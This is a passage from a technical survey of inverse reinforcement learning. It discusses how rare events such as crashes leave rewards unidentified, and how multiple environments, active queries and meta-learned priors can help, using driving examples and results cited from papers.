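If none of the recorded trips involves ice, and the possibility of ice affected none of the recorded choices, every hypothesis about the driver's preferences on ice gives those choices the same probability. Let c stand for the rewards in common situations and i for the rewards on ice. Bayes' rule then gives

P(i | data) = Σ P(i | c) P(c | data), where the sum runs over all candidates for c

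If the observer's prior treats i and c as independent, then P(i | c) = P(i), and even a million trips on dry roads leave the observer's beliefs about ice unchanged. If the driver chose a route partly to avoid ice, that choice is evidence only about an average, which can hide the reward for a rare outcome.

Data from common situations can change the observer's opinion about a rare one if the prior links the two. IRL methods usually make this link by sharing features. For example, a single weight for "passing within a metre of an object" covers both a parked car and a child. Suppose the observer initially expects a penalty of 10 in each case, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 10. Many recordings of parked cars then show that the penalty for those is 2. What the observer now believes about the child depends on the correlation in the prior:

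| Correlation assumed in the prior | Expected penalty for passing a child | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 8.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 1 (one shared weight) | 2 | 0 |

No child appears in the recordings, so all four rows fit them equally well. The shared weight leaves no uncertainty, and it is probably badly wrong here. Sharing is reasonable in other cases, since a minute of delay probably bothers the driver as much on a bridge as on any other road. But more recordings of parked cars can't show whether sharing is reasonable here.

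*Data for IRL* describes this as a general difficulty, because how much a value matters, and whether it applies at all, depends on context. It gives the example that someone's views on nuclear disarmament reveal little about how they weigh safety against freedom in a pandemic. One commenter on the post doubts that this is a crucial obstacle and thinks people's planning errors and false beliefs are much harder to deal with.

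### Situations that people avoid

Some situations are missing because the driver is good at driving. A careful driver doesn't enter a flooded underpass, so the recordings never show what the driver would want once inside. If entering is worth D less than taking another road, a Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 1 enters with probability

1 / (1 + eᴰ)

For D = 10, a sighting occurs once in about 22,000 opportunities, and for D = 20, once in 485 million. Each additional unit of badness makes a sighting about 2.7 times rarer. The worst situations can therefore have the least data, even if the driver passes the underpass every day.

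Staying out is some evidence. After 30,000 opportunities without a single entry, the observer can be 95% confident that the probability of entering is below 1 in 10,000, so D is at least 9.2. Doubling that lower limit to 18.4 would take about 300 million opportunities. The limit also applies only to entering as a whole, so the observer still can't tell whether a driver already in the water would rather reverse, drive on or abandon the car. A planner might need this information if it controls the car less skilfully than the driver and ends up in places the driver never goes.

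*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that, for a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator with known dynamics, two reward functions lead to the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and by changes to state-action pairs that the demonstrator reaches with probability zero. Even unlimited data cannot settle these differences, so the rewards for those pairs can take any value. The result extends earlier theorems about finite sets of states to general state spaces, including those with continuous quantities such as speed and position.

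In a model with finitely many states, a noisy driver eventually tries every available action, so a state-action pair has probability zero only if no driver could reach it from the same starting points. A driver can reach the flooded underpass, so the only obstacle is how long the observer has to wait. If the driver is optimal, waiting doesn't help, because optimal choices never show how much worse the underpass is.

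### What the sample-size bounds depend on

For rewards that are a weighted sum of features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trips. The proof doesn't assume that the data cover all states evenly. However, their measure counts errors in each feature's weight according to how often that feature affects the driver's choices, so the measured error can be small even if the weights that matter only in rare situations are far off.

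With β = 1, a feature that distinguishes braking from swerving on every trip has an importance of 0.73 × 0.27 ≈ 0.2. If the choice arises on 1 trip in 10,000, the importance is 0.00002. The standard error of a feature's weight is roughly

1 / √(n × importance)

After 100,000 trips, the error is 0.007 for the everyday feature and 0.7 for the rare one, when the true weight is 1. Both errors contribute equally to the theorem's measure, so the total can be small even when very little is known about emergencies. The number of trips needed before the guarantee applies also grows as the least important feature becomes rarer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that no method can improve on the 1/n rate by more than a constant factor, so a better algorithm using the same data would not remove the problem.

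IRL doesn't necessarily need less data than behavioural cloning either. Under favourable conditions, the error in imitating the driver is proportional to the number of features divided by n for both methods. IRL has the advantage when the reward takes fewer features to describe than the policy.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, derive bounds for an optimal demonstrator and a finite number of states. Let ρ be the probability of the rarest state-action pair that the demonstrator ever visits. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of the demonstrator's trips required for confidence 1 − δ is

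ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ρ))

With δ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.0001, this gives the same 30,000 trips as before. The observer must also estimate where actions lead, and the data required for that grow with the length of a trip and with the square of the desired accuracy. If the observer weights errors by how often each situation occurs, the main term also grows with the number of visited state-action pairs. If the observer measures the worst error, it grows with 1/ρ instead. For a network of 100 junctions with three turns at each, the factor is at most 300 under the first measure and 10,000 under the second. These are upper limits on the data required, and Lazzati and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could need less.

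### When the observer cannot choose the data

Coverage is the extent to which the data include the states and actions that matter when a planner uses the learned reward. Many theoretical studies let the observer explore the environment and ask the demonstrator what to do in any state, which makes good coverage possible. In offline IRL, the observer has only a fixed set of recordings. Lazzati and colleagues show that the usual goal, recovering the feasible reward set, can be impossible in this setting even with infinitely many recorded trips, so they change the goal in two steps.

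Lazzati and colleagues count a reward function as compatible with the driver's behaviour if the driver's policy earns the most reward from the actual starting point. A definition from 2021 had required the policy to be optimal in every state, including states the driver never visits. Under the weaker definition, the observer doesn't need to know what the driver would do in the flooded underpass.

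However, to check that the driver was right to reject an action, the observer has to know where it leads. Suppose the driver always takes the highway, for a total reward of −12, and nobody in the recordings takes an unmarked track beside it. The track might lead to work, to a viewpoint or to a dead end. Consider reward functions that give 0 for arriving at work, 5 for the viewpoint, −20 for the dead end and x for driving along the track.

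- If x ≤ −17, the driver was right to reject the track wherever it leads, because even the viewpoint brings the total to no more than −12. These reward functions belong to the sub-feasible set.
- If x ≤ 8, the driver was right for at least one possible destination, the dead end. These reward functions belong to the super-feasible set.

If the track really leads to work, the correct condition is x ≤ −12, which lies between the two. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no larger inner set or smaller outer set can be learned from the data. Their algorithm, PIRLO, allows for sampling error by shrinking the inner set and enlarging the outer one. It sorts candidate reward functions into those that almost certainly fit the behaviour, those that almost certainly don't, and those that can't be classified from the data. An observer can use PIRLO to check the output of another IRL method, as Lazzati and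 colleagues illustrate with recordings of highway driving.

Requiring certainty restricts which reward functions can be accepted when the only recordings come from a driver who always makes the same choices. Every reward function in the sub-feasible set must then give the driver's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative. This is because an untried action might lead to the same place as the driver's action, and if it also gave more immediate reward, the driver would have been wrong to reject it.

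A driver might leave home early, giving up some sleep to get a good parking space. An observer who accepts only the sub-feasible set can't conclude that leaving early has a lower immediate reward than staying in bed. Lazzati and colleagues call this result a "bitter lesson" because it makes IRL behave more like behavioural cloning. The restriction can disappear if the observer knows where the alternative leads, for example that people who stay in bed find the car park full. A road map shows where each turn at a junction leads, but not how a car moves on ice.

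### Choices made in emergencies

Even if the observer collects enough emergencies, the choices in them may be poor evidence of what people want, because drivers have to act quickly, often in fear and with no practice. For example, a driver might value braking 4 units more than swerving but be so rushed that β falls to 0.25. That driver brakes 73% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 1 concludes that the difference is only 1 unit, and seeing more such emergencies only makes the observer more confident in this wrong estimate.

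The inferred preference can also be the opposite of the real one. If an obstacle appears half a second before impact and the driver needs a second to react, the driver never brakes. A model that treats braking as an available option will infer that the driver prefers to crash. A better model would leave out options the driver has no time to take, but these events would then provide no evidence about the driver's preferences.

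*Data for IRL* also notes that people do not always act on their values, for reasons that include temptation and social norms. False beliefs are a particular problem in emergencies because the error they cause in the inferred reward grows with the stakes. A commuter can correct a mistaken belief about traffic by trying both roads, but drivers rarely get to correct their beliefs about accidents this way because few face the same kind of accident twice.

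Simulators can expose people to emergencies without hurting anyone. Thalapanane, Senthil Kumar and colleagues (2024) note in *TRAVERSE* that driving data usually come from safe, normal conditions. They had people drive a virtual-reality simulator through traffic with various kinds of accident to study how they respond. The simulator makes rare events common, but participants know that no one can be injured, so their choices are better evidence of reflexes and skill than of how much they would give up to avoid injuring a real person.

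A driver's calm decisions beforehand may be better evidence of how bad the driver thinks a crash would be. On almost every trip, an observer can see how far the driver stays behind the lorry in front or how fast they pass a school, and the driver has time to think about these choices. The observer still has to know how dangerous the driver thinks it is to follow more closely or drive faster.

### How rare difficult events are in driving data

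In driving research, the "long tail" is the many different situations that each occur rarely. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a public collection of such situations from the driverless-car company Waymo, an automated search of driving logs selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers kept about 30% of what the search found, leaving 0.03% of the total.

Combining existing data sets doesn't necessarily provide enough observations of rare situations. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) merged 14 of the most commonly used driving data sets with language descriptions. The combined set still had too few rare scenes, so the paper added material from WOD-E2E.

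Such figures depend on what counts as rare. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces a set of 1,000 nine-second scenarios and defines the long tail partly by how rarely a situation appears in nuScenes, an older and widely used driving data set. Night driving counts as long-tail because 88% of the scenarios in nuScenes are in daylight. Overtaking and changing lanes also count. An observer can learn from ordinary recordings what people want when they overtake, but a child in the road is rarer and more serious.

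A broad category can also contain many distinct situations. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the difficulty of the long tail to rare events combined with the very large number of variables that describe a driving scene. If the right response to an event can depend on ten yes-or-no details, such as whether the road is wet or a cyclist is alongside, the event has 1,024 versions. If those versions are equally common and the event occurs on 1 trip in 10,000, each version occurs on about 1 trip in 10 million.

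Researchers often find rare situations by searching large archives for unusual clips, but this can mislead an observer trying to infer rewards. For *nuReasoning* (2026), an automatic evaluator scored more than 100,000 thirty-second clips, and experts confirmed the final 20,000. The scoring instructions give low marks to clips where the car's behaviour is "typical or unchanged" and high marks to clips where it has to brake hard or swerve. This suits a benchmark of difficult driving, and the paper warns that the resulting shares are not natural frequencies. In IRL, however, the selection would depend on the choice the observer is trying to explain.

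Suppose drivers brake in 27% of encounters, and a search keeps every clip with braking but only a tenth of the others. Braking then appears in 79% of the selected clips. The observer would infer a preference for braking, although the drivers preferred not to brake. To avoid this error, the search has to select clips based on the situation before the driver responds, or the observer has to correct for the selection.

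Another approach is to generate dangerous situations. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) notes that events such as aggressive cut-ins are very rare in ordinary driving logs. Its method, ADV-0, trains a simulated opponent to create traffic that the driving policy handles badly, then trains the policy to handle it better. The researchers design the reward themselves, crediting progress and heavily penalizing collisions and leaving the road. The simulation therefore gives the policy practice in rare situations, but it doesn't show how people would weigh the outcomes.

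### Learning heavy penalties from ten demonstrations

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) reports good results from very little data in tasks with occasional heavy penalties. The method learns a probability distribution for the reward of each action instead of a single number. Standard methods compare the average total reward of the demonstrator and the learner, so they can't distinguish a certain loss of 7 from a 10% chance of losing 70. Wu and colleagues compare the whole distributions of total reward. For any total z, the demonstrator should be no more likely than the learner to end up below z, and the method adjusts the reward distribution to reduce violations of this rule. The learner chooses actions by a measure of risk, usually the average of the worst 5% of outcomes.

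The method was tested in three settings, including a five-by-five grid and recordings of mice exploring an arena. In the grid, a risk-averse agent could go to a goal with a reliable reward or one with a variable reward, and it chose the reliable one in nine of ten demonstrations. The method recovered both goals and the variability of the second goal's reward. In the mouse recordings, the average inferred rewards had a correlation of about 0.3 with measured dopamine levels.

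In the third setting, simulated robots received a random penalty when they moved too fast or leaned too far. Half-Cheetah, for example, had a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step above a certain speed. The researchers trained a risk-averse program on each task and gave the method ten of its runs:

| Method | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional IRL | 3,469 | 886 | 1,526 |
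| Behavioural cloning | 2,828 | 346 | 1,321 |
| Demonstrator | 3,540 | 892 | 1,478 |

With only one demonstration, the method still scored 3,238 on Half-Cheetah.

These results don't remove the problem of rare events, because a penalty that applies in 10% of the steps beyond a threshold is far more frequent than one that applies in 1 trip in 10,000. At the lower frequency, the penalty would have to be 70,000 to reduce the average reward by the same amount. The demonstrators had also trained on the true penalties, so their behaviour reflected what they had learned from many failures, whereas a human driver who has never crashed can only demonstrate what they believe about crashing.

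A high score also doesn't show that the method has learned the right penalty size, because a robot that stays below the threshold avoids the penalty whether it is 70 or 7,000. In the grid, a risk-neutral agent with β = 1 would show the same preference for the reliable goal if it valued that goal 2.2 more than the other. To infer variability from that choice, the observer has to assume that the agent dislikes risk.

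The method did best when its risk measure suited the demonstrator's attitude to risk. On Half-Cheetah, a strongly risk-seeking measure reduced the score to 445. Wu and colleagues say the result depends on the prior and the chosen family of distributions, and they do not claim to recover a unique true reward. None of the tests involved people driving or a disaster so rare that the demonstrator had never experienced it.

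## Observing people in more environments and asking chosen questions

Some reward functions predict the same choices on the driver's usual trips, so more recordings of those trips can't distinguish them. An observer can often distinguish them by watching the driver under other conditions, or by asking the driver about situations that have not occurred.

When the chance of a crash is 1%, rewards A and B both make driving home worth 0.48 more than waiting at the office, although only A treats a crash as bad. On ice, where the chance is 50%, driving is worth 0.5 less than waiting under A but 0.97 more under B. With β = 1, the driver would drive home on 38% of icy evenings under A and 73% under B. If A is true, each icy evening provides about 0.26 nats of evidence, so the odds in favour of A reach 20 to 1 after about 11 icy evenings.

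The two kinds of evening together also show how bad a crash is. Let h be the reward for arriving home, c the reward for crashing and w the reward for waiting. The driver's choice frequencies give two equations:

0.99h + 0.01c − w = 0.48 on ordinary evenings

0.5h + 0.5c − w = −0.5 on icy evenings

Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.49(h − c) = 0.98, so arriving home is worth 2 more than crashing. Waiting is then worth 0.5 less than arriving home. Only a constant added to all three rewards remains undetermined, and it affects none of these choices.

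This calculation assumes that a crash is equally bad in both kinds of weather and that the driver knows the risk. A driver with reward A who believes that ice raises the chance of a crash to only 10% would still prefer driving to waiting, by 0.3. An observer who assumes the driver believes the chance is 50%, and sets the reward for waiting at 0.5, would then infer a reward of 0.62 for crashing, which would mean that the driver prefers crashing to waiting.

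### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues state the general condition for a noisy driver with a known β. In one environment, the policy gives a formula for the reward in which only the value v(s) of each state is unknown. A second environment with the same reward gives a second formula, with its own policy, dynamics, discount factor and unknown values. Setting the two formulas equal gives one equation for every state and action. With 100 junctions and three turns at each, there are 300 equations and 200 unknown values.

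These equations fix the reward up to a constant if the two environments are "value-distinguishing". This means that whenever two functions Φ and Ψ satisfy

Φ(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) = Ψ(s) − γ̃ Σ p̃(s′|s,a) Ψ(s′) for every s and a

at least one of them is constant. Here γ and p belong to the first environment, γ̃ and p̃ to the second. Each side is a potential-shaping term with its sign reversed. As *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, the reward stays ambiguous if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same new reward.

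The fork in the road shows how a second environment helps. Four pairs of rewards predicted that the driver would choose Go 80% of the time. Now the observer also watches on nights when the road home closes after one step, so that a driver who stays is stranded and the trip ends with no further reward:

| Reward for Go | Reward for Stay | Chooses Go on ordinary nights | Chooses Go when the road is about to close |
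|---|---|---|---|
| −0.22 | −1.61 | 80% | 80% |
| 1.00 | −1.49 | 80% | 92% |
| 5.87 | −1.00 | 80% | 99.9% |
| 15.87 | 0.00 | 80% | almost 100% |

A driver who chooses Go on 92% of these nights must have the second pair. The last two rows are hard to tell apart in practice, because the driver almost never stays in either.

Two environments can satisfy the condition and still be too similar to be useful. In the crash example, the observer finds h − c by dividing the difference in the driver's log odds by the difference in the chance of a crash. If the observer's estimate of the log-odds difference is off by 0.1, comparing crash chances of 1% and 50% gives an error of about 0.2 in h − c, while comparing 1% and 1.1% gives an error of 100. Cao and colleagues note that the same sensitivity to estimation error arises in larger problems.

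*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the condition into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, the test places two tables side by side, I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ, where T¹ₐ and T²ₐ hold the dynamics of the two environments. It then stacks the results for all actions and finds the rank, which is the number of independent columns. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1, or 199 for 100 junctions. The test uses only the dynamics and discount factors, so an observer can run it before watching anyone. Small errors in estimated dynamics can change the rank, and the paper gives a stricter version of the test that allows for this.

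They also prove that some rewards remain ambiguous however many environments the observer uses. This happens when the state includes something, such as the weather, that changes independently of the driver's actions and of everything else in the state. Adding 5 to every reward on rainy days doesn't change the driver's choices, because the driver can't make it rain. A planner that also can't change the weather can choose the best actions without knowing whether the 5 was added.

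For this reason, Rolland and colleagues also show when observing someone in two environments is enough to plan in a third. It is enough exactly when observing them in the third would narrow down the reward no further. In a simulated grid of 400 states with changing wind, the reward was never identifiable, but after observing experts under four different wind patterns, the researchers could compute the best policy for other wind patterns.

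All these results require a known behavioural model, because more environments don't help an observer who can't rule out any planner.

### Choosing which environments to observe

An observer who can choose the environments may need very few. Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter who can set any dynamics and watch an optimal demonstrator whose reward depends only on the state. The experiments have two stages:

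1. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the demonstrator choose in each pair between staying in one and moving to the other. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state.
2. In every other state, the demonstrator chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The experimenter raises α if the demonstrator gambles and lowers it if not, halving the remaining range each time.

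With 100 states, the first stage takes about 7 rounds to find the best state and 7 to find the worst. Another 7 rounds determine all the other rewards to within 1% of the range between best and worst. The method can't determine the unit of reward or a constant added to every reward.

The gambles measure the risk of a crash at which the driver would rather wait, which can't be seen on ordinary evenings. But nobody can ethically offer a real driver gambles on crashing, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter with a limited set of environments. At each step, their algorithm picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of remaining reward functions. They prove that it eliminates almost as many as the best possible strategy, using only a logarithmic factor more experiments. In their maze tests, where the largest reward was 10, even the best result from any single maze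 had an error above 5.

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by regret instead. For each available environment, they find the policy with the lowest expected regret under the observer's current beliefs about the reward. They then ask for a demonstration in the environment where this lowest expected regret is largest.

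If the observer considers A and B equally likely, an ordinary evening has no regret, because driving is best under both. On ice, driving loses 0.5 if A is true and nothing if B is true, an average of 0.25. Waiting loses 0.485 on average. The lowest regret is therefore 0.25, and it would be 0.65 with a 90% chance of a crash. Under this rule, the observer would choose the most dangerous road available, so studies of real drivers have to exclude unsafe roads or use a simulator.

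In a small maze with three goals and patches of lava, the method located all three goals after two demonstrations in each of three mazes. In a fixed maze, the demonstrator only ever went to the nearest goal. The researchers then tested a version based on adversarial IRL in larger simulations. It learned from 50 demonstrations, and they trained new policies on the learned reward in environments where they had not observed the expert. In these results, 100 is the expert's score and 0 is that of random actions:

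| Source of demonstrations | Continuous maze | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments chosen by regret | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Environments chosen at random | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| One environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| One environment, behavioural cloning | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

For Hopper and Half-Cheetah, the improvement came from using several environments, and choosing them carefully added nothing. Careful choice did help in the maze and for Swimmer, although copying Swimmer's movements beat every reward-learning method because the movements transferred so well. The approach also takes a lot of computation, as the number of policies to train grows with the square of the number of rounds.

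### Requesting the most informative demonstrations

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the first method for choosing dynamics that comes with a guarantee on how many demonstrations it needs. Active IRL means that the learner chooses what to observe next. Much earlier work of this kind stays in one environment and chooses states to ask about. For example, Ondrej Bajgar and colleagues proved guarantees for a Bayesian method of this type in 2025. In the new method, the learner chooses from a fixed list of environments:

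1. In a warm-up phase, it requests demonstrations in each environment in turn.
2. It estimates the reward weights from all the demonstrations so far, ignoring the parts of the reward that each environment can't reveal.
3. For each environment, it calculates how much information another demonstration would add to what it already has.
4. It requests a demonstration where the gain is largest, then returns to step 2.

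Information here means how strongly the driver's choices would respond to a small change in a reward weight. For a single choice between two actions with β = 1, it is the product of their probabilities multiplied by the square of the change in their relative value. Raising the reward for crashing by 1 raises the value of driving by 0.01 on an ordinary evening and by 0.5 on ice. The information is therefore 0.62 × 0.38 × 0.01² ≈ 0.00002 on an ordinary evening and 0.38 × 0.62 × 0.5² ≈ 0.06 on ice. If the other rewards are known, one icy evening gives as much information about the reward for crashing as 2,500 ordinary ones.

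Let n be the number of rounds and m the number of demonstrations in each. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, Villin and colleagues bound the regret in the worst of the available environments by

d* × d / (n × m)

where d counts the independent parts of the reward that the environments can reveal together, and d* is a related number that also reflects the randomness of outcomes. The bound holds if the warm-up takes at most half the rounds and m is not too large. The number of environments affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. If the learner simply keeps taking turns, the number of environments replaces d in the bound. With 100 sets of road conditions and d = 5, the bound for active selection is 20 times lower, although both are upper limits and the real difference may be smaller.

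The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator follows the maximum-causal-entropy model with a known β (Villin and colleagues call its inverse the temperature). If the demonstrator departs from this model, the bound gains a term proportional to how far they fall short of it. For environments outside the list, the bound has another term for the parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals. Further demonstrations don't reduce that term, so if the list contains only dry roads, the inferred reward for crashing on ice may never be corrected.

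In a test with 100 random mazes, active selection needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case regret that taking turns reached with 100. The guarantee doesn't cover this version of active selection, which skipped the warm-up. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. In a separate test, Villin and colleagues trained on ten random environments that differed to varying degrees, then measured the worst regret over 1,000 new ones. After 100 demonstrations, the worst regret was 0.126 for active selection without the warm-up, 0.136 with it, 0.165 for environment design and 0.196 for taking turns. When all the training environments revealed the same information, choosing between them made no difference.

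The demonstrators were programs that followed the assumed model exactly. The algorithm often selected mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The program wandered these mazes at random, which revealed that all the squares it could reach were equally good. But a person in the same maze might search for a hidden exit, stop moving or complain, and the learner would misread any of these as a preference for particular squares. Environment design usually avoids impossible tasks because no policy does much better on them than any other, so the regret is close to zero.

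### Asking about situations that have not happened

Questions can cover situations that are too dangerous to arrange. Suppose the observer asks the driver whether arriving home or crashing is better. With β = 1, the driver would choose arriving home 88% of the time under A and 27% under B. If A is true, it takes about four answers on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favour. The question works because it compares the two outcomes directly, whereas a choice to drive reflects only their average.

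Real people would almost always prefer arriving home, so this question wouldn't show how bad they think a crash is. A question about risk can show that. If driving carried a 10% chance of a crash, a driver with reward A would still rather drive than wait, while one who values a crash at −10 would rather wait. But the answer is only useful if the driver understands what a 10% chance means.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, generate such questions automatically. Their method, ReQueST, works as follows:

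1. A model learns from recorded behaviour what situations look like and how actions change them.
2. A search algorithm uses the model to construct imaginary sequences of events.
3. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and the process repeats from step 2.
5. When the person is satisfied with the predictions, a planner uses the learned reward.

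The search looks for four kinds of sequence. The first kind causes the most disagreement between the networks, such as a school without a speed sign when it is unclear whether the school or the sign matters. The second has the highest predicted reward, so that the person can catch bad behaviour that scores well. The third has the lowest predicted reward, which provides examples of danger. The fourth differs most from everything the person has already labelled.

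In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square and avoid a trap in the opposite corner. During training it started near the goal and almost never came near the trap, but in the final test it started near the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position in the test data, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods limited to questions about events in the training environment recognised none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST also outperformed these methods in a car-racing game and in recognising handwritten digits.

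*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) applies ReQueST in a simulated 3D environment and reports about a tenth of the unsafe behaviour that reinforcement learning typically requires. The method's main assumption is that people can recognise unsafe or nearly unsafe situations. How well it works on a real robot was still unknown.

ReQueST's labels show which situations are unsafe, but not how unsafe they are. In the experiments, the designer gave each of the three labels a fixed reward in advance, so a scratched bumper and a dead pedestrian would receive the same penalty if the person called both unsafe. Reddy and colleagues note that the method could also use comparisons or a finer scale, and a planner that must weigh small risks against delay would need one of these.

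### What people mean by an answer

Reddy and colleagues used simulated people whose answers came directly from the true reward, so their experiments don't test whether real people's answers about imagined emergencies match how they would act. A driver might say they would wait if the risk were 10%, then drive home on an evening with that risk. The answer may be the better guide to the driver's preferences if they drove because they were tired or misjudged the road, but it may also describe a more careful person than the driver is. An observer can compare answers with behaviour for everyday risks, such as following a lorry too closely, but agreement there doesn't guarantee agreement about a crash.

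Even a sincere answer needs a behavioural model. The usual one assumes that people compare the total rewards within two clips of behaviour. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this total the partial return and propose that people judge clips by regret instead. The regret of a clip is the sum over its steps of

V(s) − Q(s,a)

which measures how much worse each action was than the best one available. The probability of preferring one clip still follows the Boltzmann formula, with lower regret in place of higher reward.

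Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference between partial return and regret with a car and a brick wall. In one clip, the car speeds towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the impact. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Suppose a scrape has a reward of −5 and a crash has a reward of −100. The partial returns are 0 and −5, so with β = 1 the usual model predicts that people prefer the first clip 99.3% of the time. But the first clip has a regret of 100, because the car was safe at the start and can't avoid the crash by the end. The second clip, which most people would presumably prefer, has a regret of 0 if a scrape was the best possible outcome.

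An observer who assumes partial return when people judge by regret will learn a reward equal to Q(s,a) − V(s), which is

r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s)

This is the true reward after potential shaping, with the driver's value function as the potential. A planner can use this shaped reward safely on the same roads, but it may fail when the dynamics change. Comparisons interpreted with the wrong model can therefore bring back the ambiguity they were supposed to remove.

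Luck can also distort the inferred reward. Suppose one clip shows a driver with reward A getting home safely on ice, and another shows the driver waiting. Someone who judges outcomes prefers the first clip, which scores 1 against 0.5, while someone who judges decisions prefers the second, because driving was a mistake that happened to turn out well. An observer who mistakes the second person's answers for judgements of outcomes infers a reward of 0 for arriving home instead of 1. This error is especially likely when accidents are rare, since most clips of a risky decision end well. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is presented.

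Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, the regret model always identifies a reward with the correct best policies. The partial-return model can fail to do so when answers contain no noise, when trips can vary in length, or when each clip has only one step. For example, raising every reward by 1 adds the same amount to two clips of equal length, so comparing them can't show the change. At the fork, the same change would keep the driver from ever going home. In their grid-world study of real people's preferences, the regret model predicted the answers better and led to policies that better matched people's interests. But it assumes that people can recognise the best action, which is doubtful for a skid that few drivers have had to control.

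### Questions that never come up

A method for choosing questions is limited to situations that someone has listed or that a model can generate. In the digit test, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the final test only 0 to 4. ReQueST could still generate questions about 0 to 4 because its model had learned from images of all ten digits. If the model had not been trained on any 3s, it might not have generated one. A model that has learned only from dry roads may not generate a realistic skid.

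If questions don't have to look as realistic, the search can go further from the recordings, but the results are mixed. In the trap task, the search had to be free to place the agent anywhere, including positions it was unlikely to reach in training. In car racing, the best questions were limited to situations that were possible under the model. Unrealistic images of a road can also be hard for a person to interpret, a problem that doesn't show up with simulated people.

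Choosing questions by uncertainty can also miss important questions when all the candidate rewards share a wrong assumption. If every candidate uses the same weight for passing close to a parked car and passing close to a child, many recordings of parked cars will make the learner certain about both. The candidates then all give nearly the same weight to passing close to a child, so neither expected regret nor information gain gives a reason to ask about it. ReQueST's search for unfamiliar sequences could still produce a scene with a child, but the person's answer would only help if the reward model could give the child a separate weight.

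## Filling gaps with knowledge from other tasks, people and texts

If a driver has never come across a flooded road, their behaviour doesn't show what they would want there, and asking them helps only if someone thinks of the question. An observer can also use information from the driver's other tasks, from other drivers, from the state in which people leave their surroundings, or from written text. These are all ways of choosing a prior, because the inferred preference depends entirely on the prior when the driver's own choices contain no evidence.

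### Demonstrations of related tasks

A driver's trips to work, to the shops and to a school have something in common, because on all of them the driver avoids obstacles and keeps a distance from people. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use such common structure to learn a new task from a few demonstrations. They look for starting weights θ from which a small step on a few demonstrations,

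φ = θ − α × (gradient of the prediction error on those demonstrations)

leads to weights φ that predict other demonstrations of the same task well. The search picks the θ that works best across all the training tasks. For a new task, the observer starts at θ and takes a few steps. These can't move the weights far, so θ acts as a prior.

The method assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. Suppose an observer learns θ from commuters and then watches an ambulance driver. The starting weights include a heavy penalty for running a red light, and two ambulance trips that meet only green lights would leave that penalty in place.

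*Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) presents MPG, a method that learns from a few demonstrations of the target task, many recordings of related tasks, and the learner's own practice at the target task. MPG builds the reward from two parts.

The discriminator d is a neural network that takes one demonstration of a task and a single state and action, and estimates the probability that an expert at that task would take that action in that state. Its positive training examples are actions from the same task, and its negative examples are actions from other tasks and from the learner's own attempts. Because the network trains on many tasks, it can recognise expert behaviour in arrangements that the few target demonstrations didn't include.

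The proximity function p estimates how many steps the learner is from the nearest expert state. Training pushes p as high as possible under two constraints: p is 0 in expert states, and p(s) can exceed p(s′) by at most a fixed amount ζ when s′ is the next state. The value of p then reflects the shortest known way back. The full reward is

r(s,a,s′) = d(s,a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)]

With ζ = 0.001 and λ = 100, as in the experiments, each step back towards expert behaviour earns 0.1.

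The proximity term is potential-based shaping with Φ = −λp and γ = 1, so it helps guide the learner but provides almost no information about what the demonstrator wants. Any information about people's preferences that MPG transfers from other tasks is in the discriminator.

The tests covered a maze, a block-stacking task and seven tasks for a simulated robot arm, with 2 to 25 demonstrations of the target task and 200 of each related one. MPG succeeded 81.2% of the time on average. This was 24.7 percentage points better than the best of nine other methods on each task, although the margin varied a lot:

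| Task | MPG | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 94.1% | 96.0% |
| Stacking blocks | 61.6% | 25.9% |
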